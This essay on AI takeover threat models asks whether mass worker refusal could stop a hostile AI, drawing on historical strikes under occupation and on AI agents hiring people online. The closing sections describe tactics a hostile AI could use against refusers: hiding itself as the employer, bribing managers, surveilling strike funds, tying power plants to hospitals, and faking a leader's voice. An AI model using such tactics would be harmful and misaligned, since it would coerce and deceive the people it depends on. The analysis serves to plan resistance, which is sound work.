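The strongest reason to doubt that mass refusal would work is that an AI could recruit willing workers elsewhere instead of persuading its existing staff. If 0.5 percent of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers were willing to work for an AI they knew to be hostile, it would have about 18 million people, not far from the tens of millions that Cotra and Lee think it would need. The AI might therefore survive even if 99.5 percent refused. The willing share could also be higher than 0.5 percent, since most people in the Zurich experiments would do work they thought wrong if the pay was high enough, though the harm there was small.

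But many of those 18 million would have the wrong skills. Suppose 20,000 people in the world can maintain a certain chipmaking machine, and the AI needs 5,000 of them. If one in 200 is willing, the AI gets only 100. It could train some of the other willing people, but most of those best able to teach them would have refused to work for it.

Many willing workers would also live far from where the AI needed them. A mining district with 10,000 workers would supply about 50 willing ones, so the other recruits would have to move there. Their new neighbors would notice them and know why they had come, and a government outside the AI's control might prosecute them or seize their savings. Someone who would take the job in secret might not take it under those conditions. The AI could house recruits behind a fence, but then it would need people to build the housing and bring the food.

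### Replacing the air traffic controllers

The 1981 air traffic controllers' strike is a good test of how quickly an employer can replace skilled workers. On August 3, about 11,400 of 17,272 controllers walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, a special investigation by the NTSB, the federal transport safety board. President Reagan told them to return to work or lose their jobs. He dismissed over 10,000 according to Krakowski's *Air Traffic Control Facility Staffing* (2008), and more than 11,000 according to *FAA Staffing* (1991), a report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress.

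The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Traffic Controllers Strike* estimated on the evening of the first day that about 60 percent of scheduled flights had taken off. After that, capacity ranged from 75 to 83 percent of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had lost about two-thirds of its controllers but only about a fifth of its capacity.

The FAA managed this partly by restricting flights and partly by using people who already knew the work. Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier* counted some 3,000 supervisors, 5,000 controllers who hadn't struck and 900 military personnel, about half the former staffing. The FAA had also believed before the strike that it employed more controllers than it needed, according to *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986).

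Finding applicants was easy. Within five hours, 1,763 people in New York City had applied for the strikers' jobs, Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported. Turning them into controllers took much longer. The table combines figures from McLure, Krakowski and GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991), which disagree about how many were left after the strike:

| | All controllers | Fully qualified |
|---|---:|---:|
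| July 1981 | 16,200 | 13,200 |
| Just after the strike | 4,700 to 6,700 | 3,400 to 5,000 |
| September 1985 | 12,500 | 8,300 |
| September 1990 | 17,200 | 10,800 |

The 1990 total includes about 2,200 supervisors, whom the earlier totals left out, so comparing the totals exaggerates the recovery. Krakowski, who ran the FAA's air traffic organization, dated the return to full staffing to 1992, eleven years after the strike. By then almost 28,000 people had entered the FAA's screening program and 57 percent had passed. Of those who passed and went to the centers that handle planes between airports, about 72 percent fully qualified. If the screening pass rate was the same for every kind of post, the FAA needed about 2.4 recruits for each fully qualified controller at those centers.

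Before the strike, controllers took four to five years on average to qualify. The government waived some promotion rules and roughly halved that time, but after four years the New York center had replaced only 57 of the 243 fully qualified controllers it had lost. Location was part of the problem. When the FAA asked for volunteers to transfer to its most understaffed centers, about 500 people offered nationwide, but only 30 were interested in New York. The FAA later offered allowances of up to 20 percent of salary at some of its busiest facilities, but GAO found that these attracted fewer experienced controllers than the FAA had expected.

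But the FAA lifted the last of the special traffic restrictions in December 1983, well before it had replaced the skill it lost. It relied heavily on overtime, and safety probably suffered. The safety board had concluded in 1981 that the FAA kept the system running without compromising its basic procedures. But in 1986 GAO reported that the Flight Safety Foundation, an outside body it had consulted, thought the system was less safe than before the strike. An AI that cared little about human lives might accept much greater risks than the FAA did.

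Most of the people who kept the planes flying had no reason to think they were helping an enemy. If the supervisors and military controllers had refused too, only 5,000 people would have been left, less than a third of the former workforce. The strike is therefore better evidence of how long it takes to replace skilled workers than of whether replacements would come forward for a hostile AI. An AI might train newcomers faster than the FAA could, especially if it had recorded the strikers at work.

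How much a slow recovery would hurt the AI depends on how long it could manage without the work. The time needed to train replacements protects refusers only if it is longer than the AI can wait. If power station operators walked out, the AI would need replacements within hours or days. If chip factory engineers walked out, the chips it already had might keep running for years. It would grow more slowly but have time to train new engineers.

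### What people already do for AI agents

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, is weak evidence that an AI could easily find workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the site on February 20, 2026, less than three weeks after its launch. The site reported 539,000 registered workers, but they found only 303 public listings. The median pay was $25 and the median listing had 29 applications, yet workers had filled under 3 percent of the places on offer. A single listing could ask for hundreds of people, and the site's figure of 12,049 "bounties" matched the total number of places in the 303 listings. Semafor's count of more than 11,000 job ads may also have counted places rather than listings.

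YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other posts that weren't tasks left 779. Of these, 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot and 676 as coming from a human. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled, and two rival sites were nearly empty. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. So there were far more people looking for work than AI agents offering it, and it is unclear how many of those people have ever worked for an AI.

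The sign-ups are weak evidence about whether people would work for a known enemy. Signing up is free, and the tasks include holding up a street sign for a photo. Nobody has to give up another job or explain to the neighbors why they are helping an enemy. Somebody who would take $25 for a harmless errand might refuse any sum to keep a hostile AI's data center running. The sign-ups show that an AI could quickly advertise to a huge number of people, but the site later reported only 776,000 of them, about 4 percent of 18 million.

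A hostile AI might also get around refusal by hiding that it is the customer. Mehta and Deshkumar found that at least 99 of the site's 303 listings came through channels built for software, although people can use those channels too. The site labeled nearly all of these posters as human, so workers couldn't tell what had hired them. Even if everybody knew that a hostile AI existed, a person paid to photograph a substation might not know they were working for it. The AI could split some of its work into such errands and hire through ordinary-looking companies. It would have a much harder time hiding from somebody who ran a power station for it every day.

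Finally, some people would side with the AI openly, because they thought it deserved to rule or had become attached to it. There is very little data on how many. Survey answers could be misleading, because people who said they would help an imaginary AI might not help a real one that threatened their families, and people who meant to help might not admit it. If one worker in 100,000 felt this way, there would be 36,000 of them worldwide. They could not replace millions of strikers, but they might matter a great deal once the AI needed only a few hundred people. They would also be hard to deter, and could start learning the necessary jobs years in advance.

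### When the AI needs fewer people

Each job that the AI automates reduces the number of willing people it has to find. The table shows what share of the world's 3.6 billion workers would be enough, first if every willing person could do the work, and then if only 1 in 100 had the right skills and could get there in time:

| Workers needed | Willing share, if all are suitable | Willing share, if 1 in 100 is suitable |
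|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 million | 1 in 120 | 5 in 6 |
| 1 million | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 36 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 500 | 1 in 7.2 million | 1 in 72,000 |

As long as the AI needs 30 million workers, the outcome depends heavily on how many of the people willing to work for it are suitable. That matters much less once it needs only 500, and it could then afford to pay each of them far more. Paying 30 million workers an extra $5,000 a year would cost $150 billion, while paying 500 workers an extra $1 million a year would cost $500 million.

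On the other hand, each remaining worker would be harder to do without. Using Kremer's model, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) find in *O-Ring Automation* that workers' incomes can rise when machines take over only some tasks, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. If a vast automated economy depended on only 500 people, a walkout by a few dozen could do enormous damage, at least until the AI replaced them.

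How fast it could do that depends on why those jobs hadn't been automated. If they needed knowledge that nobody had managed to record, replacing the workers might take years, as it did with the controllers. If robots had trouble fitting into crawl spaces, almost any healthy adult with an earpiece could take over. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and hire people for the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or repairing it. Only some of that work is easy to learn.

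Studies of factories suggest that the remaining crews could be small. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a trial in which robots took over tasks that one operator had done in a motor factory. During a run of just over five hours, the extra human help added only about 0.5 percent to production time. One person might be able to look after dozens of such stations, but the trial still needed someone there. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) uses a model to estimate that once robots become dexterous enough, people will be needed for only about 6 of 75 steps in assembling electronics, and that a small technical crew could handle those. Today's robots fall well short of that dexterity.

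People might keep a few jobs for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves, within an economic model, that people will still do some of the work in an essential physical task if automating all of it would take more computing power than will ever exist. This would leave workers some leverage, but the proof doesn't show that any real task meets this condition, or that more than a handful of people would do the remaining work.

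Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that replacing people with AI workers could make strikes ineffective. Even dictators today rely on soldiers, officials and a broad workforce, all of whom can refuse. The paper is mainly about leaders who use AI to seize power, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that seizes power for itself. The warning is about AI systems that can do both physical and mental work better than people, so it applies fully only near the end of the process shown in the table.

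*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that people could lose influence without a coup or a hostile AI, and without anyone intending it. States and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, they lose the influence that came with being needed. A workforce could therefore lose most of its power to strike through ordinary automation, years before it learned that the AI was hostile.

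## Workforces under a known enemy: who stopped and who went on

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to keep working for a hostile AI, but many people have faced that choice under an occupier or dictator they wanted defeated. Dutch railway staff kept working for more than four years during the Second World War, then stopped almost overnight. German miners and railwaymen in 1923, Norwegian teachers in 1942, Belarusian factory workers in 2020 and the staff of a Ukrainian nuclear plant since 2022 have faced similar choices. Whether the hostile power fell depended largely on armies, money and diplomacy, so these cases are more useful for seeing how many workers refused together, how quickly, and what kept them going.

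### Four years of trains, then a strike

Savenije and Vastenhout report in *Beladen transport* (2022) that the Dutch railway company, NS, had just over 32,000 employees when Germany invaded in May 1940. Its directors consulted senior officials and the commander of the Dutch army, then offered the German railways their "loyal" cooperation to keep running NS themselves.

NS went on to carry German soldiers, prisoners and Dutch men conscripted to work in Germany. From 1942 it also took Jews, Roma and Sinti to the Westerbork transit camp and from there to the German border. The Railway Museum's *Controversial services* lists 148 trains used to deport Jews in 1942 alone, and says NS billed the SS. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, puts the company's profit from the deportations at more than 400,000 guilders. NS had helped deport some 107,000 of the Netherlands' 140,000 Jewish residents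 before it stopped running trains, according to *Dutch railroad reckons with Holocaust shame 70 years later*.

Everyone at NS knew the trains served the occupier. It is less clear what they knew about the fate of the people inside. The directors always said they hadn't known the trains' final destination. But some trains carried boards reading "Westerbork-Auschwitz", and in March 1943 NS received an order to prepare a train to Sobibor every Sunday.

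Some staff did set limits. When NS asked in April 1942 for volunteers to work on the German railways, at their existing pay plus an allowance for travel and lodging, hardly anyone came forward. At Almelo, the station master and the manager of the buffet refused to put up signs banning Jews until NS, after a long correspondence with the Germans, told them to. The police arrested a railway assistant in Aalten for sheltering two Jewish people for a few days, and he lost his job. So people who wouldn't take a new job with the enemy kept doing their old one. Most of the workers a hostile AI needed at first would also already be in their jobs.

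Staff at the Dutch railways (NS) also kept working during the strikes of 1941 and 1943. In February 1941, about 300,000 people stopped work to protest the persecution of Dutch Jews. In the spring of 1943, strikes against forced labor spread across the country. Savenije and Vastenhout write that when somebody sent out a telex in 1943 calling on NS staff to stop work, superiors stepped in at once and arrests followed. The directors thought it was too early to strike.

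On Sunday, September 17, 1944, as Allied paratroopers were landing near Arnhem, the Dutch government in exile called a general railway strike over Radio Orange, its London station, to obstruct German troop movements. More than 30,000 employees took part, according to the Railway Museum's *The railway strike*. That was over 90 percent of the workforce, if it was still about as large as in 1940.

The Germans had ordered everyone to hand in their radios in 1943, but many people had kept or built one. The directors also received a coded message, "Versteeg's children should now go to bed". According to the Railway Museum's *Versteeg's Children*, this was a prearranged sign that the broadcast was genuine. Willem Hupkes, the acting head of NS, was indignant that nobody had warned him, but he went into hiding like his staff and ran the company's side of the strike from a converted bathroom.

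The strike lasted nearly eight months, but the strikers had expected liberation within weeks or even days. NS had set aside a month's pay for everyone in case an invasion interrupted wages, so a short strike looked affordable. (It had paid the money out in May, but the Germans had made staff give it back.) Many might have stayed at work if they had known how long the strike would last, but by the time they found out, going back would have meant presenting themselves to the Germans as strikers.

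At Harlingen, a port in Friesland, the station master, Tijs Visser, didn't want to strike, and two-thirds of his staff kept working. Most railway workers elsewhere in the province stopped. Both groups had heard the same broadcast and faced the same occupier, so Visser probably explains the difference. One of his shunters, Hendrik Wietsma, went into hiding partly because he feared Visser would give the strikers' names to the Germans.

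Punishment was less systematic than the strikers had feared. German troops burned down two railway families' homes in Geldermalsen, and a Dutch newspaper later reported that about a thousand families had suffered badly from reprisals. But the Germans concentrated on the war and made little effort to hunt for strikers. Many strikers soon came home from hiding, according to TracesOfWar's *De 30 duizend spoorwegstakers die moesten onderduiken* (2019), because the Germans had found a way to manage without them. By November 1 German crews were running trains to a fixed timetable, so the strike had very little military effect, although it was a remarkable success as an act of coordination.

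### Refusal on state pay in the Ruhr

French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, on January 11, 1923, after Germany fell behind on its reparations for the First World War. They were a much milder enemy than the Nazis or a hostile AI, since they mainly wanted coal. The German chancellor, Wilhelm Cuno, called for passive resistance, and parliament voted to pay for it.

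The German government let people choose how to resist, asking them to rely on "their own intelligence, their knowledge of the details and facts", according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Germans defend Ruhr Valley French and Belgian invasion Ruhrkampf 1923*. On January 20, French soldiers arrested five leading coal owners for refusing to deliver coal. Two days later, 75,000 workers in mines and steel mills went on strike. Railwaymen removed rails, blocked lines with idle cars and took down station signs. The French brought in their own railway staff, who needed several months to get the trains running properly.

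Early press reports suggested that the resistance might collapse within weeks. On January 31, *Fomenting Strike* (1923), in New Zealand's Evening Post, reported that Berlin had paid railwaymen for January and February to remove their incentive to work, and that shopkeepers, who expected to suffer first, were demonstrating against the strikers so effectively that the men were going back. The next day, the Evening Post's *Railwaymen Back Down* (1923) reported that strikers at Recklinghausen, who had sent the French commander an ultimatum, now wanted to resume work, and that he had told them to apologize first. These were brief cables, and the first came from Düsseldorf, which the French had occupied since 1921, so they may have reflected the occupiers' hopes. In Bad Kreuznach, in the occupied Rhineland, the French put up posters asking striking railwaymen to return, but none did.

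The miners resisted mostly without striking. *A History of the German Republic* (Rosenberg, 1936) describes miners who worked normally and piled up coal at the pithead, then walked off in indignation when French troops arrived. The French, with the help of foreign laborers, cleared the coal with great difficulty and left, and the miners came back and piled up more. Rosenberg thought this was a farce and that the government should have stopped all work. But the tactic let miners deny the French their labor without giving up their wages or letting the mines flood. Power station staff could not do the same to an AI, because it would use the electricity as they produced it.

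Refusing could still be dangerous. French authorities imposed between 120,000 and 150,000 sentences, mostly expulsions from the region. The families of expelled officials had four days to follow them, according to Century Ireland. At Bochum station, French troops killed two Germans and wounded four after workers refused to obey orders. In late March, soldiers killed thirteen workers, which provoked more protests and sabotage. Cooperating was risky too, since neighbors might threaten anyone who rode the French-run trains or call them a traitor. By April, though, some miners had gone back to work and some coal was reaching France.

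The German government ended the campaign on September 26, when it could no longer afford it, though not everyone wanted to stop. German History in Documents and Images' *Workers in Duisburg Demonstrate in Favor of Maintaining Passive Resistance* shows workers calling for it to continue, though they had posed for the photograph to strengthen other people's resolve. Morgan Philips Price, a British journalist, wrote after a week in Essen that workers there despised the government in Berlin and hated the one in Paris. Schools History's *End of Passive Resistance in the Ruhr* reproduces part of his report, in which miners expected a settlement to give their region's coal to foreign financiers and abandon the miners themselves.

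### Teachers, factory workers and nuclear operators

In Norway, the collaborationist government of Vidkun Quisling created a compulsory teachers' union in February 1942, as part of a plan to train children in Nazi ideas. An underground group of teachers circulated a short statement refusing to join, for each teacher to copy, sign and send in. Estimates of how many did so range from about 8,000 to 12,000, out of a total of 12,000 to 14,000 teachers. Each teacher who signed took a personal risk, but because the wording was the same, nobody had to compose a protest or stand out by writing a bolder one.

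The government closed the schools for a month and threatened to dismiss the teachers. In March it arrested about 1,100 men and later sent around 500 of them to forced labor in the Arctic. Most of the others still refused to join the union, and the government gave up trying to make them. But joining was all the teachers had refused to do. They wanted to keep teaching, and Quisling had nobody to replace them with, so they could succeed completely without giving up their jobs for good.

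In August 2020, Alexander Lukashenko claimed about 80 percent of the vote in a presidential election in Belarus, and riot police beat people who protested. Within days, workers walked out or held meetings at some of the country's biggest state factories, including the Minsk Tractor Works and the potash producer Belaruskali. On August 17, workers at a factory in Minsk shouted "Leave!" at Lukashenko as he spoke to them, and much of the country soon saw the video.

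But few factories stopped completely, and most were working normally again within weeks. Managers threatened strikers with dismissal, police arrested members of strike committees, and many workers were on short contracts that their employers could decline to renew. Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the opposition candidate, by then in exile, called a national strike for October 26. Students marched and some private businesses closed, but the large state factories mostly kept running.

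Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. That autumn Russia declared the plant its property, set up a company to run it and pressed the staff to sign new contracts. Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that had employed them, told them not to sign and kept paying them. Russian forces detained many workers, some of whom later described beatings and torture.

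In early February 2024, the plant's managers told International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors that 4,500 people worked there for the Russian company, compared with a staff of about 11,500 before the invasion. Some of the 4,500 had come from Russia, so at most 39 percent of the original staff had signed. The managers also barred anyone still employed by Energoatom from entering. But the war had driven many people away regardless of what they thought of the contract, and Russia needed fewer staff because the reactors had stopped producing electricity in September 2022. Some who refused to sign had also kept coming to work for nearly two years, because an untended nuclear plant would have endangered their own town.

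### Paying people who refuse

The Dutch strike shows how difficult it is to run a strike fund under enemy occupation. If the one recorded refund of a month's salary, 140 guilders, was typical, paying 30,000 strikers would have cost 4.2 million guilders a month, or about 32 million over the whole strike. The month's pay that NS had set aside would have covered just over an eighth of the total.

The rest came mainly from the National Support Fund, which supported people in hiding. Iman van den Bosch and Walraven van Hall founded it, according to Diplomat Magazine's *Financing the resistance* (2018), and van Hall and his brother Gijs built an underground bank to collect and distribute the money. The fund began with gifts, then took loans that it promised to repay after the war. Its organizers also swapped forged government securities for genuine ones worth 51 million guilders while a Dutch Nazi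 was president of the central bank. They then cashed the genuine ones, supposedly to pay workers whose factories had closed.

Hundreds of couriers, mostly women, carried the strikers' wages and food coupons across the country by bicycle. Of about 2,000 people who distributed money for the fund, the Germans arrested and killed 82, including Walraven van Hall. One courier in Amsterdam kept a notebook with the names and addresses of the strikers she paid, which could have been disastrous if the Germans had found it.

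The strikers also quarreled about who should hand out the money. In Amsterdam, a group of communist railway workers wanted to help distribute it, but the directors feared their influence and backed a staff representative named Brouwer. German police arrested him at a strike meeting, and he remained convinced that the communists had betrayed him. Whoever controls a strike fund has power over the strikers, so even people on the same side may fight over it.

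In the Ruhr, by contrast, the government could easily pay people openly because it still ruled the rest of Germany. It eventually covered between 60 and 100 percent of wages in the region. In August, the Evening Post's *Passive Resistance* (1923) reported an agreement under which miners were paid even for days of passive resistance. But the stoppages deprived Germany of coal and tax revenue, and the government paid largely by printing money. A dollar cost 17,000 marks at the beginning of 1923 and 4.2 trillion by the end. The resistance was not the only cause of the inflation, but it made it much worse, and the wages that supported the resistance lost their value.

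A government resisting a hostile AI might make the same mistake if it promised to pay tens of millions of people who had stopped producing anything. Strikers can't buy food if the strike has also cut off the food supply. Stockpiling food and fuel beforehand would help, as would paying only the specialists whose absence would do the most damage.

In Belarus, the solidarity fund BYSOL raised donations for people who had lost their jobs. But a worker deciding whether to walk out couldn't know how much it would pay or for how long, and the authorities later prosecuted people who had donated. Energoatom could make a more reliable promise of pay because the workers were already on its payroll.

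### What separated those who stopped from those who went on

The table divides the Dutch case in two, because the same workforce behaved so differently before and after the broadcast.

| Workforce | Public call to refuse | Pay for those who refused | Main punishments | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch railways, 1940 to September 1944 | An unofficial telex in 1943 | None arranged | Dismissal, arrest | Almost none |
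| Dutch railways, from September 1944 | Government in exile, confirmed to directors | One month, then a secret fund | Burned homes, arrests, fear of worse | Over 30,000, within days |
| Ruhr, 1923 | German government | 60 to 100 percent of wages | Expulsion, prison, some shootings | 75,000 on strike within eleven days; widespread for eight months |
| Norwegian teachers, 1942 | Underground teachers' group | No regular pay | Camps, forced labor | A clear majority, within weeks |
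| Belarusian factories, 2020 | Opposition channels, later an exiled candidate | Uncertain donations | Dismissal, arrest, beatings | Many walkouts within days, few full stoppages |
| Zaporizhzhia plant, from 2022 | Ukrainian state employer | Existing wages | Detention, reported torture | At most 39 percent signed in the first two years |

The severity of punishment is the worst guide to who stopped working and who went on. The Norwegian teachers faced forced labor in the Arctic and most still refused, while the threat of dismissal kept many Belarusians at work. German rule in the Netherlands was certainly no gentler in September 1944 than in 1943. Punishment still matters, since workers might have refused far more often without it.

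Seeing other people refuse was also not enough to make workers stop. Dutch railway staff almost certainly knew about the 300,000 people who went on strike in 1941, and Belarusians watched one another's walkouts on their phones. Colleagues may have more influence than strangers, as the Harlingen case suggests, but the visible example there was a boss who stayed.

Replacement pay fits the results better. The two longest mass stoppages were funded, and the Belarusian strikes, which had little funding, faded quickly. But pay can't have started the Dutch strike, because the railway workers stopped before anyone had arranged to pay them for seven more months. The Norwegians managed with very little money, which was easier because they were refusing something other than their jobs. Pay seems to explain how long people could keep refusing better than it explains whether they began.

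The factor that best separates those who stopped from those who went on is whether they heard a public call from someone they already believed had a right to direct their work. The Dutch heard from their government, and their directors accepted the call. The Ruhr workers also heard from their government, the teachers from fellow teachers, and the nuclear staff from the company that had hired them. Many Belarusians trusted Tsikhanouskaya, but she had no authority inside a tractor factory, where the managers told people to keep working.

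This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only five workforces, which differed in several ways at once. Whoever had authority over the workers often also had money to pay them. The Dutch strike call came when people thought the war was nearly over, and similar calls in 1942 might have failed. Testing this would require a case in which a trusted government called a strike when workers had no prospect of pay or rescue.

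Expecting rescue may also have given workers a selective incentive to strike, separate from strike pay. Dutch railway workers who thought the Allies would arrive within weeks could expect to answer for their choice soon afterwards. NS dismissed Visser in December 1945 for ignoring the call to strike, on the advice of a committee that reviewed wartime conduct. Someone who keeps working for the losing side may therefore do worse than Olson's free rider.

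### The workforces nobody commemorates

After the war, NS gave each of the roughly 30,000 strikers a medal and produced plaques and decorative tiles to honor the strike. Its directors presented the strike as the natural result of a spirit of resistance that had existed throughout the company from the beginning. But NS staff had kept the trains running for the occupier for about 52 months, some 87 percent of the occupation, and had been on strike for fewer than eight.

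The record of those 52 months is much thinner. The Germans destroyed many documents before they left, and Savenije and Vastenhout found that the company's annual reports and minutes contain strikingly little about the deportations. When the historian A.J.C. Rüter wrote in his study of the strike that NS had cooperated "loyally", Hupkes objected, and criticism from people connected to NS delayed the book for several years, until 1960. No historian has since published an equally thorough study. NIOD, the Dutch institute for war and genocide studies, began one in 2024, which the railways are funding and which is due to run until 2026.

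The Dutch railway strike was the only one of its size in occupied Europe. In Belgium, the railways also ran deportation trains. According to a historical account quoted in Travel Tomorrow, the company's board never discussed them, and its director general felt he had no other option because the same railway supplied the population with food. A search for famous refusals would miss cases like Belgium's.

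All five workforces here attracted attention because many of their members refused at some point, so the table is not evidence that workers usually refuse. A random sample of power stations, post offices and factories under occupation would probably consist mostly of places where people disliked the occupier but still went to work. Comparing the Dutch railways in 1943 and 1944 is more reliable than counting successes because it shows what changed within one workforce, though historians would have paid less attention to that workforce too if it had never struck.

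### If the employer were an AI

When Dutch railway workers went on strike, the Germans restored a fixed timetable in about six weeks because they had railwaymen of their own. The French brought crews to the Ruhr, and Russia sent staff to Zaporizhzhia. A hostile AI would have no home country full of trained people who wanted it to win. Some people would side with it and others would take its money, but a strike as complete as the Dutch one could hurt it far more than the Dutch strike hurt the Germans.

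A hostile AI's workers would also find it harder to see the harm as somebody else's. The Dutch railway company NS had dismissed its Jewish employees in November 1940, more than a year and a half before the first deportation trains, so most of the workers who later ran those trains were not in danger themselves. If an AI threatened everyone, no group of workers could feel safe. It could still try to divide them by harming a few groups first and assuring the rest that they were useful.

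Workers would also have to consider what else their labor supported. Dutch trains carried potatoes as well as soldiers, and when famine came in the winter of 1944, the Germans blamed the railway strike, although their own ban on shipping and the frozen waterways did more to cause it. The Ruhr's shopkeepers had also turned against strikers. Workers could leave a plant with a clearer conscience if it served only data centers, so an AI that wanted its power stations to keep running could make sure that each also supplied a hospital, whose patients would be harmed by a walkout before the AI was.

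An AI could watch workers far more closely than the Germans did. The National Support Fund depended on cash, forged paper and women on bicycles whom the police didn't think to search. An AI that monitored bank transfers and street cameras might find such a network in days. Strikers would do better to arrange their pay, food and hiding places before they needed them.

A hostile AI could also make better offers. In 1942, every Dutch railway worker got the same invitation to work in Germany, and nearly all ignored it. EHRI's *Stukken betreffende de verstrekking van extra voedsel aan werkwillige spoorwegarbeiders, 1944* catalogs a file on extra food for railway workers who were willing to work, another crude incentive. An AI that knew each worker's debts and friendships could instead look for influential people like Visser. Suppose it relied on 5,000 power stations with a million staff in total.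 Paying each station's manager an extra $100,000 a year would cost $500 million, a tenth of the cost of paying every worker an extra $5,000. If the managers had as much influence as Visser, two-thirds of the staff might stay.

The call to strike would perhaps be the hardest thing to reproduce. An AI could imitate a prime minister's voice on the radio, either to call off a strike or to start one too early and identify who joined. The Dutch used a prearranged phrase, which would still work against an AI that had never learned it. But railway workers learned from the phrase only that the call was real. They also believed that the people making it were about to win, would repay the lenders and would remember who had gone to work. A government driven into hiding by an AI would have to persuade workers of all this without an army approaching.
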